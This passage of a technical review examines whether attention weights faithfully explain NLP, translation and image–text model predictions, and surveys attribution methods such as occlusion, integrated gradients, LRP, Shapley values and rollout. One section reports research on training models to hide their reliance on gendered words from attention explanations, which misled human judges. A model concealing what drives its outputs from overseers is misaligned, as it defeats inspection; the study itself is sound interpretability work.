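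Retraining the models from eight random starting points gave a baseline for how much attention weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between runs, so the adversarial weights found for those patients are less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained their own adversarial models. Each had to reproduce the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original ones, using a single set of parameters for every text. This is harder than searching for new attention weights one example at a time, but it was still possible. On IMDB, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, reached an F1 score of 0.905. They concluded that attention weights can be manipulated, but considerably less easily than the per-example search had suggested.

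In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave frozen attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without context. On IMDB, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with weights from the original BiLSTM and 0.700 with weights from the adversary. On the diabetes dataset, the corresponding scores were 0.404, 0.753 and 0.503. The adversary's weights worked as well as the originals only on an anaemia dataset, where they had also stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the attention layer learns real information about which words are useful during ordinary training.

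This is good evidence for relevance but not for an effect within the model. The context-free network performed poorly when guided by the adversary's IMDB weights, yet the adversary itself scored 0.905 with them. Its recurrent encoder had presumably spread the content of the useful words across so many positions that the model no longer needed to attend to the words' own positions.

Whether an explanation must be unique depends on the claim. If someone offers a heatmap as a plausible account of a prediction, a second heatmap doesn't refute it. It is a stronger claim that a review received a negative verdict *because* the model attended to "waste", and that claim is hard to defend if attending to "was" would have produced the same verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that it makes sense to require uniqueness under this stricter definition, and say their own adversaries should make anyone looking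 for one true, faithful interpretation hesitate.

Even so, requiring an attention map to be unique is too strict. A review may contain both "waste" and "terrible", either of which would be enough for a negative verdict, and a map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but not false. "Was" is different because it carries no opinion of the film. Its position can replace that of "waste" only because the encoder mixes information from surrounding words into each position. The alternative map is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that attention to an encoded position can be read as attention to the original word there.

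### Models trained to hide what they use

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) penalised models during training for attending to words that they needed. They trained one BiLSTM to distinguish surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. The penalty reduced the share of attention on gendered words from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained without those words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was still using them.

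BERT behaved similarly on film reviews to which the researchers had added an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. The largest share of attention that any head gave to the review dropped from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. The method did not work for the BiLSTM, whose accuracy on the same task dropped from 76.9% to about 61%.

Three graduate students then judged 50 of the occupation model's predictions under each set of weights, shown as highlights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the penalised model's weights. They rated the penalised model's highlights almost as trustworthy as the original ones, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The judges agreed almost perfectly, but there were only three of them.

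Hiding a model's reliance on certain words reduced performance more in translation. In an English–German model with a recurrent encoder and decoder, source words aligned with the output word received 20.6% of the attention, and the BLEU score was 24.4. A mild penalty on this attention reduced the share to 7.0% and BLEU to 23.7, and a stronger one reduced the share to 1.1% and BLEU to 20.6. Even the last score was higher than that of a model with equal weights (18.5) or no attention (14.9).

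These results prove that an input that receives almost no attention can have a large effect. They don't show how often this happens in models that weren't trained to conceal anything.

### When the model reads two texts or writes one

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, 2019) argued that the negative results came from the choice of task. In a classifier with a single input text, the weight of a word depends only on that text, and they showed that the attention layer works like a gate on each position. In sentence-pair tasks and translation, the weights also depend on a second text or on the translation so far. Vashishth and colleagues therefore replaced the weights in all three kinds of task, both by training a model with equal weights from the start and by imposing equal or shuffled weights on a model that had learned its own.

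| Dataset and task | Score with learned weights | Trained with equal weights | Equal weights imposed after training | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentiment | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp, rating | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN, question answering | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k, translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
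| News Commentary, translation (BLEU) | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

The tasks clearly differ, but attention can still matter if it acts as a gate, because a gate can decide what gets through. Imposing equal weights on the trained IMDB model lowered its score by 6.3 points. Fixing the weights before training tests whether the task requires learned attention, while replacing them afterward tests whether the trained model depends on them. On Multi30k, a model that never had learned attention weights keeps two-thirds of the usual score, so the task can largely be done without them. But a model that has learned its own weights loses almost all of its score when they are replaced.

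The collapse on SNLI has a simpler cause than the paper's explanation suggests. The task is to decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the simpler of the two models tested, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the premise's vectors, so the hypothesis can influence the answer only by changing the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the hypothesis's influence entirely, even though all the weights are on the premise. Accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give.

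Similar caution applies to cross-attention between modalities. Replacing a captioner's weights stops the words written so far from selecting parts of the picture, so a large drop in caption quality does not measure the picture's contribution alone. Unlike the SNLI model, the captioner's decoder still has direct access to those words after the replacement.

Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights inside transformers. BERT's accuracy fell substantially even on tasks with a single input text, unlike that of the recurrent classifiers. In a translation transformer, shuffling the cross-attention between encoder and decoder caused some of the largest drops in translation quality. The early finding that predictions barely depend on attention weights therefore doesn't extend to models built mainly from attention layers.

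Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested how changing the attention weights affected each word produced by a German–English model with recurrent networks and one attention layer. In one sentence the model attended to "verfügbar" as it wrote "accessible", and it wrote the same word when they moved the attention to "alle" ("everyone"). For each output word they tried three changes: shuffling the weights, making them equal and removing the largest one. At least one change left the word the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but for only 21% of content words. These percentages are lower limits, since other weights might have preserved more words.

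The figure was 94% for the end-of-sentence marker. Moradi and colleagues suggest that other units in the network track length, and they advise against using attention to diagnose translations that stop too early. The content words that most often stayed the same include "bit", "course" and "thank", which are presumably as easy to predict from the preceding English as "gentlemen" is after "ladies and".

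Setting all the weights to zero preserved no content words and only 9% of function words, all of them commas. So producing even a word like "the" requires some information from the source sentence, but often not from any particular position. Keeping the largest weight and spreading the rest evenly preserved 86% of the words in each group, which suggests that the exact distribution of the smaller weights matters little in this model.

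A follow-up paper, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), used the three changes to the weights to compute a score, the percentage of output words that change under all three. It then added a training objective that rewards the model for abandoning its original word when the weights are altered. For German–English, the score rose from 76% to 89% for content words and from 32% to 86% for function words. For Czech–English, it rose from 78% to 89% for content words and from 33% to 82% for function words. Translation quality did not fall. Making the attention more concentrated did not by itself raise the score for content words.

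A high score means that the output depends on the weights, which a faithful attention map requires, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are on the right words. The penalised models of Pruthi and colleagues sometimes attended one or two positions away from the correct one, and a translation model that did so consistently could still score well. Moradi and colleagues used a single attention head because heads may differ in how faithful they are. Their percentages therefore don't describe a transformer.

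### Attention and information about the output

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) examined whether the vectors with the most attention also contain the most information about the output. Wen and colleagues pooled the vectors that ranked first for attention in each test example, then those that ranked second, and so on. They estimated each pool's *mutual information* with the output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then compared the ranking by attention with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to highly attended positions.

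The average τ depended on how the model calculates its attention scores. It was 0.80 for additive attention, in which a small network scores each position, 0.74 for a version with a deeper network, and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. A BiLSTM with additive attention reached 0.92. Most current cross-attention layers are in transformers, which use scaled dot-product attention, not the additive attention that gave the highest values. Even the 0.45 isn't a direct measurement of cross-attention, because classification has no query and Wen and colleagues used a learned vector in its place.

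These values are much higher than those of Jain and Wallace partly because they measure something different. Jain and Wallace compared weights with the importance of input words within each text, while Wen and colleagues compared them with the information in encoded vectors, pooled over a whole dataset. Even with an average of 0.92, the map for any particular text can be misleading. Wen and colleagues also found that the order of the weights means little when the weights are nearly equal, and that making them more uneven raised τ or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 settings.

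Wen and colleagues regard their results as robust because τ hardly changed for adversarial models of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained. On one news dataset, the adversary's weights had a divergence of 0.664 from the originals, near the maximum, yet accuracy was 96% and τ fell by only 0.05. The two maps highlight almost entirely different positions for nearly identical predictions, and both get a high score, so the score doesn't show which words mattered. Each map may still be informative about its own model's vectors. Wen and colleagues say that further work must connect the attended vectors to the model's input.

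### From positions back to inputs

Later papers reach different conclusions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the 2019 dispute relied mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* is more favourable to attention and maintains that its "efficient" weights give minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in language tasks that require context. Kadem and Zheng call attention a "partial but valuable" signal once interventions have tested it, and recommend using heatmaps to form hypotheses.

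That recommendation is sensible, provided that the intervention matches the hypothesis. Altering the weights can establish whether an output depends on a particular pattern of attention over encoded positions, but not which raw input mattered, as another experiment by Pruthi and colleagues illustrates. They labelled biographies as male or female solely by the pronouns in them and trained a BiLSTM to attend to other words. After training, they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and the model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. A BiLSTM trained without any pronouns reached only 63.3%, so the first model must have used the pronouns by passing their information to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. A model with no recurrent encoder, which couldn't pass information this way, fell to about 50% when the researchers zeroed the same weights.

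## How the alternative attribution methods work

Attribution methods score each part of the raw input by its contribution to one output, whereas changing the attention weights tests a step that comes after the encoder has mixed the inputs. The full set of scores is called a *saliency map*. Critics of attention used such scores in 2019 when they compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by them could use the gradients instead.

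Bastings and Filippova's argument applies to a model developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Most attribution methods follow the computation from those words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Attention isn't much more convenient, because computing gradients takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the network. But Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method, and the methods differ a great deal in what they measure.

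### Removing an input

The most direct method is leave-one-out, also called *occlusion*:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the full input, such as the score of one answer. For text, one version replaces a word's vector with zeros and another leaves the word out. The method needs one run for each word or image patch, plus one for the full input, so a picture of 576 patches takes 577 runs. Removing larger pieces saves time, as in SPES, a method for speech that perturbs whole regions of a spectrogram.

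When occlusion replaces a word with a vector of zeros, a network that has never seen such a vector in the middle of a sentence may react to the unfamiliar input as much as to the missing word. Occlusion can also miss the influence of redundant clues. Suppose a model decides whether a post shows a dog from a clue p in the picture and a clue c in the caption, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. If either clue is enough, the score is min(p + c, 1). When both are present, removing one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns zero to each clue. If the model needs both clues, the score is p × c, and occlusion assigns 1 to each.

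Value zeroing applies the same idea to encoded positions, so only part of the model has to run again each time. But its scores apply to those positions, which mix information from several inputs, and not to the original inputs themselves. In its original form, it also measures the change in one layer's output rather than in the model's answer.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

One run forward and one backward give the gradients, ∂f/∂xᵢ, for all inputs at once. Bastings and Filippova call what a gradient measures *sensitivity* and distinguish it from the input's actual contribution, which gradient × input estimates:

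sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If a forecast of a river's level rises by 3 cm for every millimetre of rain, its gradient with respect to rain is always 3 cm per millimetre. Gradient × input multiplies this by the rainfall, so it is zero in a dry week, when rain contributes nothing to the forecast.

Gradients mislead where a function has levelled off. In the model that needs only one clue, a slight change in either clue leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b to the real one:

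sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between b and x

As both clues rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each clue receives 0.5. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Computing the average usually takes dozens of backward passes, and the result depends on the baseline b. If b is a black image, every black pixel scores zero, however much it matters, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. Text has no obvious neutral input, so researchers use zero vectors or a row of mask tokens.

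### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the numbers that produced it. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights w and adds them up, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

so an input that supplied 30% of a sum receives 30% of its relevance. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a principle that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) places at the centre of the method. The same review notes that early versions for transformers left out the feed-forward blocks.

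Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values. CP-LRP, a version from 2022, treats the weights as fixed and sends all relevance to the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide it equally between the two. In the earlier example with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and values of 3, 1 and 11, the three positions supply 1.5, 0.4 and 1.1 of the output. AttnLRP gives their values 0.75, 0.2 and 0.55, and gives their weights the same amounts. It then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax using a linear approximation:

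R(zᵢ) = zᵢ (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ))

Here aᵢ is a weight and zᵢ is the score that the softmax turned into it. Queries and keys share the result equally.

The equal split is a convention that affects claims about modalities. In cross-attention the values come from the encoded picture, so half of a head's relevance goes to the picture through the values, whatever the input. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues report that the method takes about as much compute as one backward pass. They found it more faithful than the alternatives on several models, including Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model.

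LRP can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, splitting the score equally at each multiplication gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases. The paper also compares two networks for handwritten digits that shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave the same map for both networks. Neither network had a softmax, so the size of the discrepancy in ordinary attention is unknown.

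*Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of LRP lose part of the relevance because they ignore positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to trained forecasters and averages the absolute scores over many samples. This ranks the inputs overall but doesn't show whether each one raised or lowered the forecast.

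### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an attribution method the N inputs are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The score of an input is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

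The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set.

A modality's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the modalities can be added, and two modalities have only two orders. Suppose a model assigns the right answer to a question about a picture a probability of 0.9 with both inputs, 0.5 with the picture alone, 0.4 with the question alone and 0.2 with neither. The picture adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The question adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. MM-SHAP applies the same method to individual tokens and adds up their scores within each modality.

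The *interaction* is the part of the output that depends on having both inputs: 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2. Shapley values divide it equally between the two, which can hide how the model combines them. The dog example shows how much:

| | Scores for picture and caption if either is enough | Scores if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
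| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values assign sensible totals, but they can't distinguish two models that would react in opposite ways to a missing caption.

Each additional input doubles the number of input sets, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, evaluates only a sample of the sets. The model also has to produce an output when some inputs are missing, which it may never have seen in training. SHAPformer, a forecasting model, handles this by masking attention to the missing inputs.

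Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, cite a proof that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. They instead use attention to define a cooperative game that takes less compute. In one of three versions, the value v(S) of a set of tokens S is the sum of the gradient-weighted attention scores from the classification token to the tokens in S. Each token then adds the same amount whatever order the tokens are added in, so its Shapley value is just its own score.

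### Attention rollout

*Attention rollout* tries to correct attention maps for context mixing. It multiplies the attention matrices A of successive layers:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

Rollout starts from the identity matrix, in which each position contains only its own input. If position 5 attends to position 2 with weight 0.8 in the second layer, and position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.5 in the first, this route adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to position 1's score. Rollout usually averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for the residual path. The method requires one run of the model and a few matrix multiplications.

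Rollout's average assumes that attention and the residual path contribute equally, although measurements in BERT put the other tokens' share below a fifth. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it passes on an attention sink's weight even if the sink contributes nothing. Its calculation doesn't depend on which output is being explained, so an image classifier gets the same map for "cat" and "dog" on a given image.

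### Relevance maps for two modalities

Rollout has no rule for cross-attention. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, provided one, together with a way of weighting the heads by gradients. For each attention layer they calculate

G = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂y/∂A)

where y is the output to explain and the multiplication is entry by entry. The gradient brings back the values that a plain attention map leaves out. A head's output is Σ aᵢvᵢ, so aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ estimates how much y would fall if someone set value i to zero. If y is simply the head's output in the three-position example, the products are 1.5, 0.4 and 1.1, exactly as with value zeroing. The weakness is the max(0, …), which discards everything that lowers y. A report of school closures that reduces an influenza forecast would vanish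 from the map.

The method then keeps three matrices of relevance: E among encoder positions, D among decoder positions, and C from decoder to encoder positions. E and D start as identity matrices and C starts as zeros. Each attention layer adds to them:

| Layer | Update |
|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | E becomes E + GE |
| Decoder self-attention | D becomes D + GD, and C becomes C + GC |
| Cross-attention | C becomes C + D′ᵀGE′ |

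E′ and D′ are versions of E and D in which each row's additions to the identity matrix sum to 1, which again gives a position's own content and the content from other positions equal weight. Suppose the encoder has two patches, and E′ has the rows (1.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 1.5). If an output position has gradient-weighted attention of 1.2 to the first patch and 0 to the second, the cross-attention update, ignoring D′, adds 2.1 for the first patch and 0.3 for the second. The second patch receives credit because the encoder mixed some of its content into the first. After the last layer, the output position's row of C is its saliency map. For models in which two modalities attend to each other, a further rule adds relevance that has passed from one modality to the other and back.

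Chefer and colleagues checked the maps with *deletion tests*, which remove inputs in order of their scores and track how fast performance falls. They ran the tests on LXMERT, an image–text model with cross-attention in both directions, using 10,000 questions about pictures. The area under the accuracy curve should be small when the most relevant inputs are removed first and large when the least relevant are removed first. One of the competing methods, partial LRP, comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used LRP to score heads without carrying relevance all the way to the input.

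| Method | Image, most relevant first | Image, least relevant first | Text, most relevant first | Text, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 51.1 | 63.2 | 21.6 | 48.7 |
| Their earlier LRP-based method | 52.8 | 61.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| Partial LRP | 52.8 | 60.9 | 24.2 | 45.2 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 54.2 | 61.3 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| Rollout | 57.2 | 58.6 | 39.3 | 32.1 |

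The new method scores best in every column, but raw attention is only two or three points behind on images. LXMERT can answer many questions without the image, which leaves less room for the methods to differ. On text, raw attention does much worse, and rollout's ranking would work better reversed, because removing the words it ranked least relevant hurt performance more than removing those it ranked most relevant.

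The correction for mixed encoder positions had little effect in LXMERT. Without it, one image score fell from 63.2 to 62.2, and the other, for which lower is better, improved from 51.1 to 50.6. Chefer and colleagues attribute the small effect to the model's image input, which consists of just 36 distinct regions.

The method had a clearer advantage in DETR, an object detector with an encoder and a decoder. Chefer and colleagues turned the maps for detected objects into outlines and compared them with human annotations on 5,000 images. The method's average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their earlier method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. To get usable scores, they lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. The results are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. A detector may rely on the road to recognise a car, and a faithful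 map would then include the road as well as the car.

These results are now dated, since the three multimodal and encoder–decoder models in the paper are from 2019 and 2020. In the one that processes words and image regions as a single sequence, the new method performed much like its predecessor, so the cross-attention rules offer nothing new for the many current models that use this design. Chefer and colleagues also recommended dropping LRP as an unnecessary complication, but AttnLRP brought it back three years later with rules for more of the network. Gradient-weighted attention has lasted better, and Eggen and colleagues built on it in 2025.

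### Time steps, features and baselines

Removing an input is harder to define for numeric series. Setting a temperature to zero does not remove it, because zero degrees is also a temperature. Replacing one hour of a smooth temperature curve with the yearly mean can create a jump that no real thermometer would record. Neighbouring hours also carry almost the same information, so removing one may barely change the output, as with the dog's caption.

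In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested gradient methods, occlusion and sampled Shapley values on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers. They generated 70 synthetic datasets with 50 features over 50 time steps, placed the signal that separated two classes at known features and time steps, and reported results for models with more than 95% accuracy. The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all the features in them, including those with no signal. Many saliency maps were hardly better than random ones.

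Ismail and colleagues got accurate maps from the same data when they treated the grid as a picture and trained an image network on it. Maps for series with a single feature were also accurate. The problem therefore seems to come from combining time and features in a model that processes data step by step, although they leave the mathematical cause open. If each encoded position represents all the features of one hour, a cross-attention weight has this limitation by design, because one number can't separate those features.

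Their remedy, *temporal saliency rescaling*, masks each time step and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. For time steps where the change is large enough, it then masks each feature in the same way and multiplies the two scores. With plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These gains are modest for a procedure that must compute a new saliency map after every mask.

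*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) avoids the mixing of time and features by treating each cell (one feature at one time step) as a separate player in a Shapley game. A day of hourly data on 14 weather variables has 336 cells, which form 2³³⁶ possible sets. TempShap samples these sets by setting every cell to its training mean and restoring the cells one at a time in random order, then repeating the process with that order reversed. Each order takes 337 runs of the model, and for a linear forecaster a single pair of orders gives exact Shapley values.

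The game's payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast, so a positive score means that a cell made the forecast more accurate, not necessarily higher. The scores can be calculated only once the true outcome is known. When Zhao and colleagues planted signals centred 9.5 and 17.5 steps into the input window, TempShap located them at 9.7 and 17.0.

The method also handles redundancy. Zhao and colleagues gave a forecaster two noisy copies of one signal and compared the credit each method assigned to the pair with the loss from removing both copies. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, leave-one-out credited the pair with 50% of that loss, and TempShap credited it with 104%. But the result depends heavily on the choice of players. When they treated whole features as players and calculated the Shapley values exactly, the pair received 347%.

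In deletion tests on real data, TempShap's performance depended on how deleted cells were replaced. Zhao and colleagues ran 27 comparisons across three datasets, three types of forecaster and three training runs. When they replaced deleted cells with their mean, TempShap's ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 comparisons and PAX-TS, a method that perturbs cells individually, in 24. When they instead used values predicted from the remaining cells, which keeps the input more realistic, TempShap beat leave-one-out in only 11 and PAX-TS in three. TempShap's scores are also computed using mean replacement, so the first test may have favoured it.

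### Testing the attribution methods

The same difficulty affects comparisons outside time series, because researchers usually judge an attribution method by comparing it with another method or by running a deletion test. You et al. did both for BERT on short excerpts from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The deletion gap in the table is the average output when the least relevant words are deleted first minus the average when the most relevant are deleted first, so a larger gap is better.

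| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You et al. use leave-one-out as their main standard and conclude that CP-LRP is better because it avoids the softmax rule. On full reviews, however, leave-one-out achieves less than half the deletion gap of either LRP version, so a method that reproduced it perfectly would do worse than both in the deletion test. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so removing one word at a time probably understates what each word contributes.

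Deletion tests aren't a reliable standard either. When Ismail and colleagues tested attribution methods on synthetic time series, the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest mostly had the lowest precision and recall in identifying the planted signal.

Sarpong and Commey report that disagreement among attribution methods is widespread. An earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. This disagreement doesn't make attention any more faithful, but it does mean that a developer who gives up attention still has to choose among conflicting saliency maps. Defenders of attention can raise this point against Bastings and Filippova, who acknowledged that some of the methods are unreliable. Occlusion and Shapley values give the dog different scores because they measure different things. Unlike attention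 weights, both scores are defined in terms of the model's output, so a developer can choose the one that fits the question.

A more independent check is to build models whose reasoning is known in advance. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) did this in *GridVQA-X*, using pictures of coloured shapes on a grid and questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. They trained one copy of the same image–text model on each of two datasets. For that question, the first dataset also contains red squares that are not left of the circle, so a model has to check positions. In the second, every red square is left of the circle, so a model can answer correctly by counting all of them.

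The second copy did learn the shortcut. Its accuracy was 100% on its own data but 49% on the first dataset, and 8% on questions that specified colour and shape and involved two reference objects. It still scored 100% on questions that didn't mention position.

A good attribution method should give clearly different maps for the model that checks positions and the shortcut model, which doesn't. MultiViz, which uses gradients, placed about 44% of its relevance on the correct objects for both. MultiSHAP, which calculates Shapley interactions between parts of the picture and words, placed 62% on the correct objects for the model that checks positions and 69% for the shortcut model. Wang (2025) had presented MultiSHAP as faithful to cross-modal reasoning. Part of the difference between its two scores may come from the data, since the shortcut model's grids have no red squares in the wrong places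 that could receive relevance.

Some of the other failures that Belsare and colleagues report are less convincing. They fault MultiSHAP for highlighting red squares in the wrong places, because these can't affect the answer. But a model that checks positions has to process those squares to rule them out, so some relevance there may be faithful. They also say that EMAP, which estimates how much of a model's performance depends on combining the modalities, "hallucinates" when it attributes about 60% to interaction in the shortcut model. But the shortcut also combines modalities, since it needs the words "red square" from the question and the shapes from the picture. EMAP isn't wrong to find an interaction, though its score doesn't distinguish a shallow one from spatial reasoning. Belsare and colleagues did not test raw attention or the method of Chefer and colleagues, so whether either would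 distinguish the two models is still an open question.

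## Agreement with human alignments and attribution scores

Hand-marked word alignments in machine translation were the first standard for attention maps that did not depend on another explanation method. Researchers can count how often a model's largest attention weight falls on the marked source word. Some also took a poor match as a reason to distrust attention as an explanation of the model, although alignments show only which words correspond in translation.

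### Attention and word alignments

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the attention of recurrent translation models with word alignments from fast-align, a statistical program that learns word correspondences from pairs of translated sentences. In five of six language directions, the most attended source word matched fast-align's choice for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words. From German into English, the figure was only 14.9%. In the German sentence they show, the attention appears to be off by one position throughout, yet the model translated well. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. The recurrent encoder may have carried each word's content into the neighbouring position, where the decoder could use it.

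Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used human alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. They measured the *alignment error rate*, which is 0 for a perfect match:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links a method proposes, and S is the set of links the annotators considered certain. P contains those certain links and any others they considered possible. Suppose the annotators mark eight links as certain and two more as possible, and a method proposes ten links, of which six are certain and one is only possible. The error rate is 1 − (6 + 7)/(10 + 8), or 28%.

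Ghader and Monz linked each output word to its most attended source word. A recurrent model with simple attention had an error rate of 60%. A version that feeds the result of each attention step into the next had an error rate of 37%, close to the 31% of GIZA++, a statistical aligner. This version also translated better than the simple model, with a BLEU score of 27.2 compared with 23.9.

However, the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average, even though its attention matched the human alignments less closely for verbs. When the model produced a noun, 68% of the attention fell on the aligned source words, compared with 49% for a verb. Some of the remaining attention for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, and Ghader and Monz conclude that the model needs these words to translate a verb. That is plausible, but they did not test whether removing this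 attention made verb predictions worse. Verbs may instead be easier to predict from the English already written.

### Why vector lengths improve alignment

Transformers soon became known for poor alignments. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) argued that these models do learn interpretable alignments, but that only suitable interpretation methods reveal them. They extracted the alignments with gradient-based scores, without retraining the model or changing its architecture.

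Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of its transformed value vector. They tested this on a German–English transformer, averaging over five training runs. At each step the decoder receives the word it has just written and predicts the next one, so a source word could align with either. When the decoder has just written "a" and must predict "student", the early layers attend to "ein" and the later layers to "Schüler". The table gives error rates for both ways of matching, and results from Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who instead set the weights on the end marker and the final full stop to zero.

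| Method | Error matched with the next word | Error matched with the word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Weights multiplied by vector lengths | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Weights with end tokens masked | 39.3% | 23.5% |
| fast-align | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| GIZA++ | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The two statistical aligners have no decoder steps, so their error is the same in both columns. Error rates from different papers are hard to compare. GIZA++ has an error rate of 21% here and 31% in Ghader and Monz's experiment, although both tested it on the same 508 sentence pairs, presumably because it was trained on different text.

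The end marker gets a large weight but has a very short value vector, so including vector lengths offsets that weight. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that 60.6% of the errors for the next word came from links to the end marker or the final full stop. Masking those tokens lowers the error more than including vector lengths does, which suggests that the lengths improve alignment largely by suppressing the same tokens.

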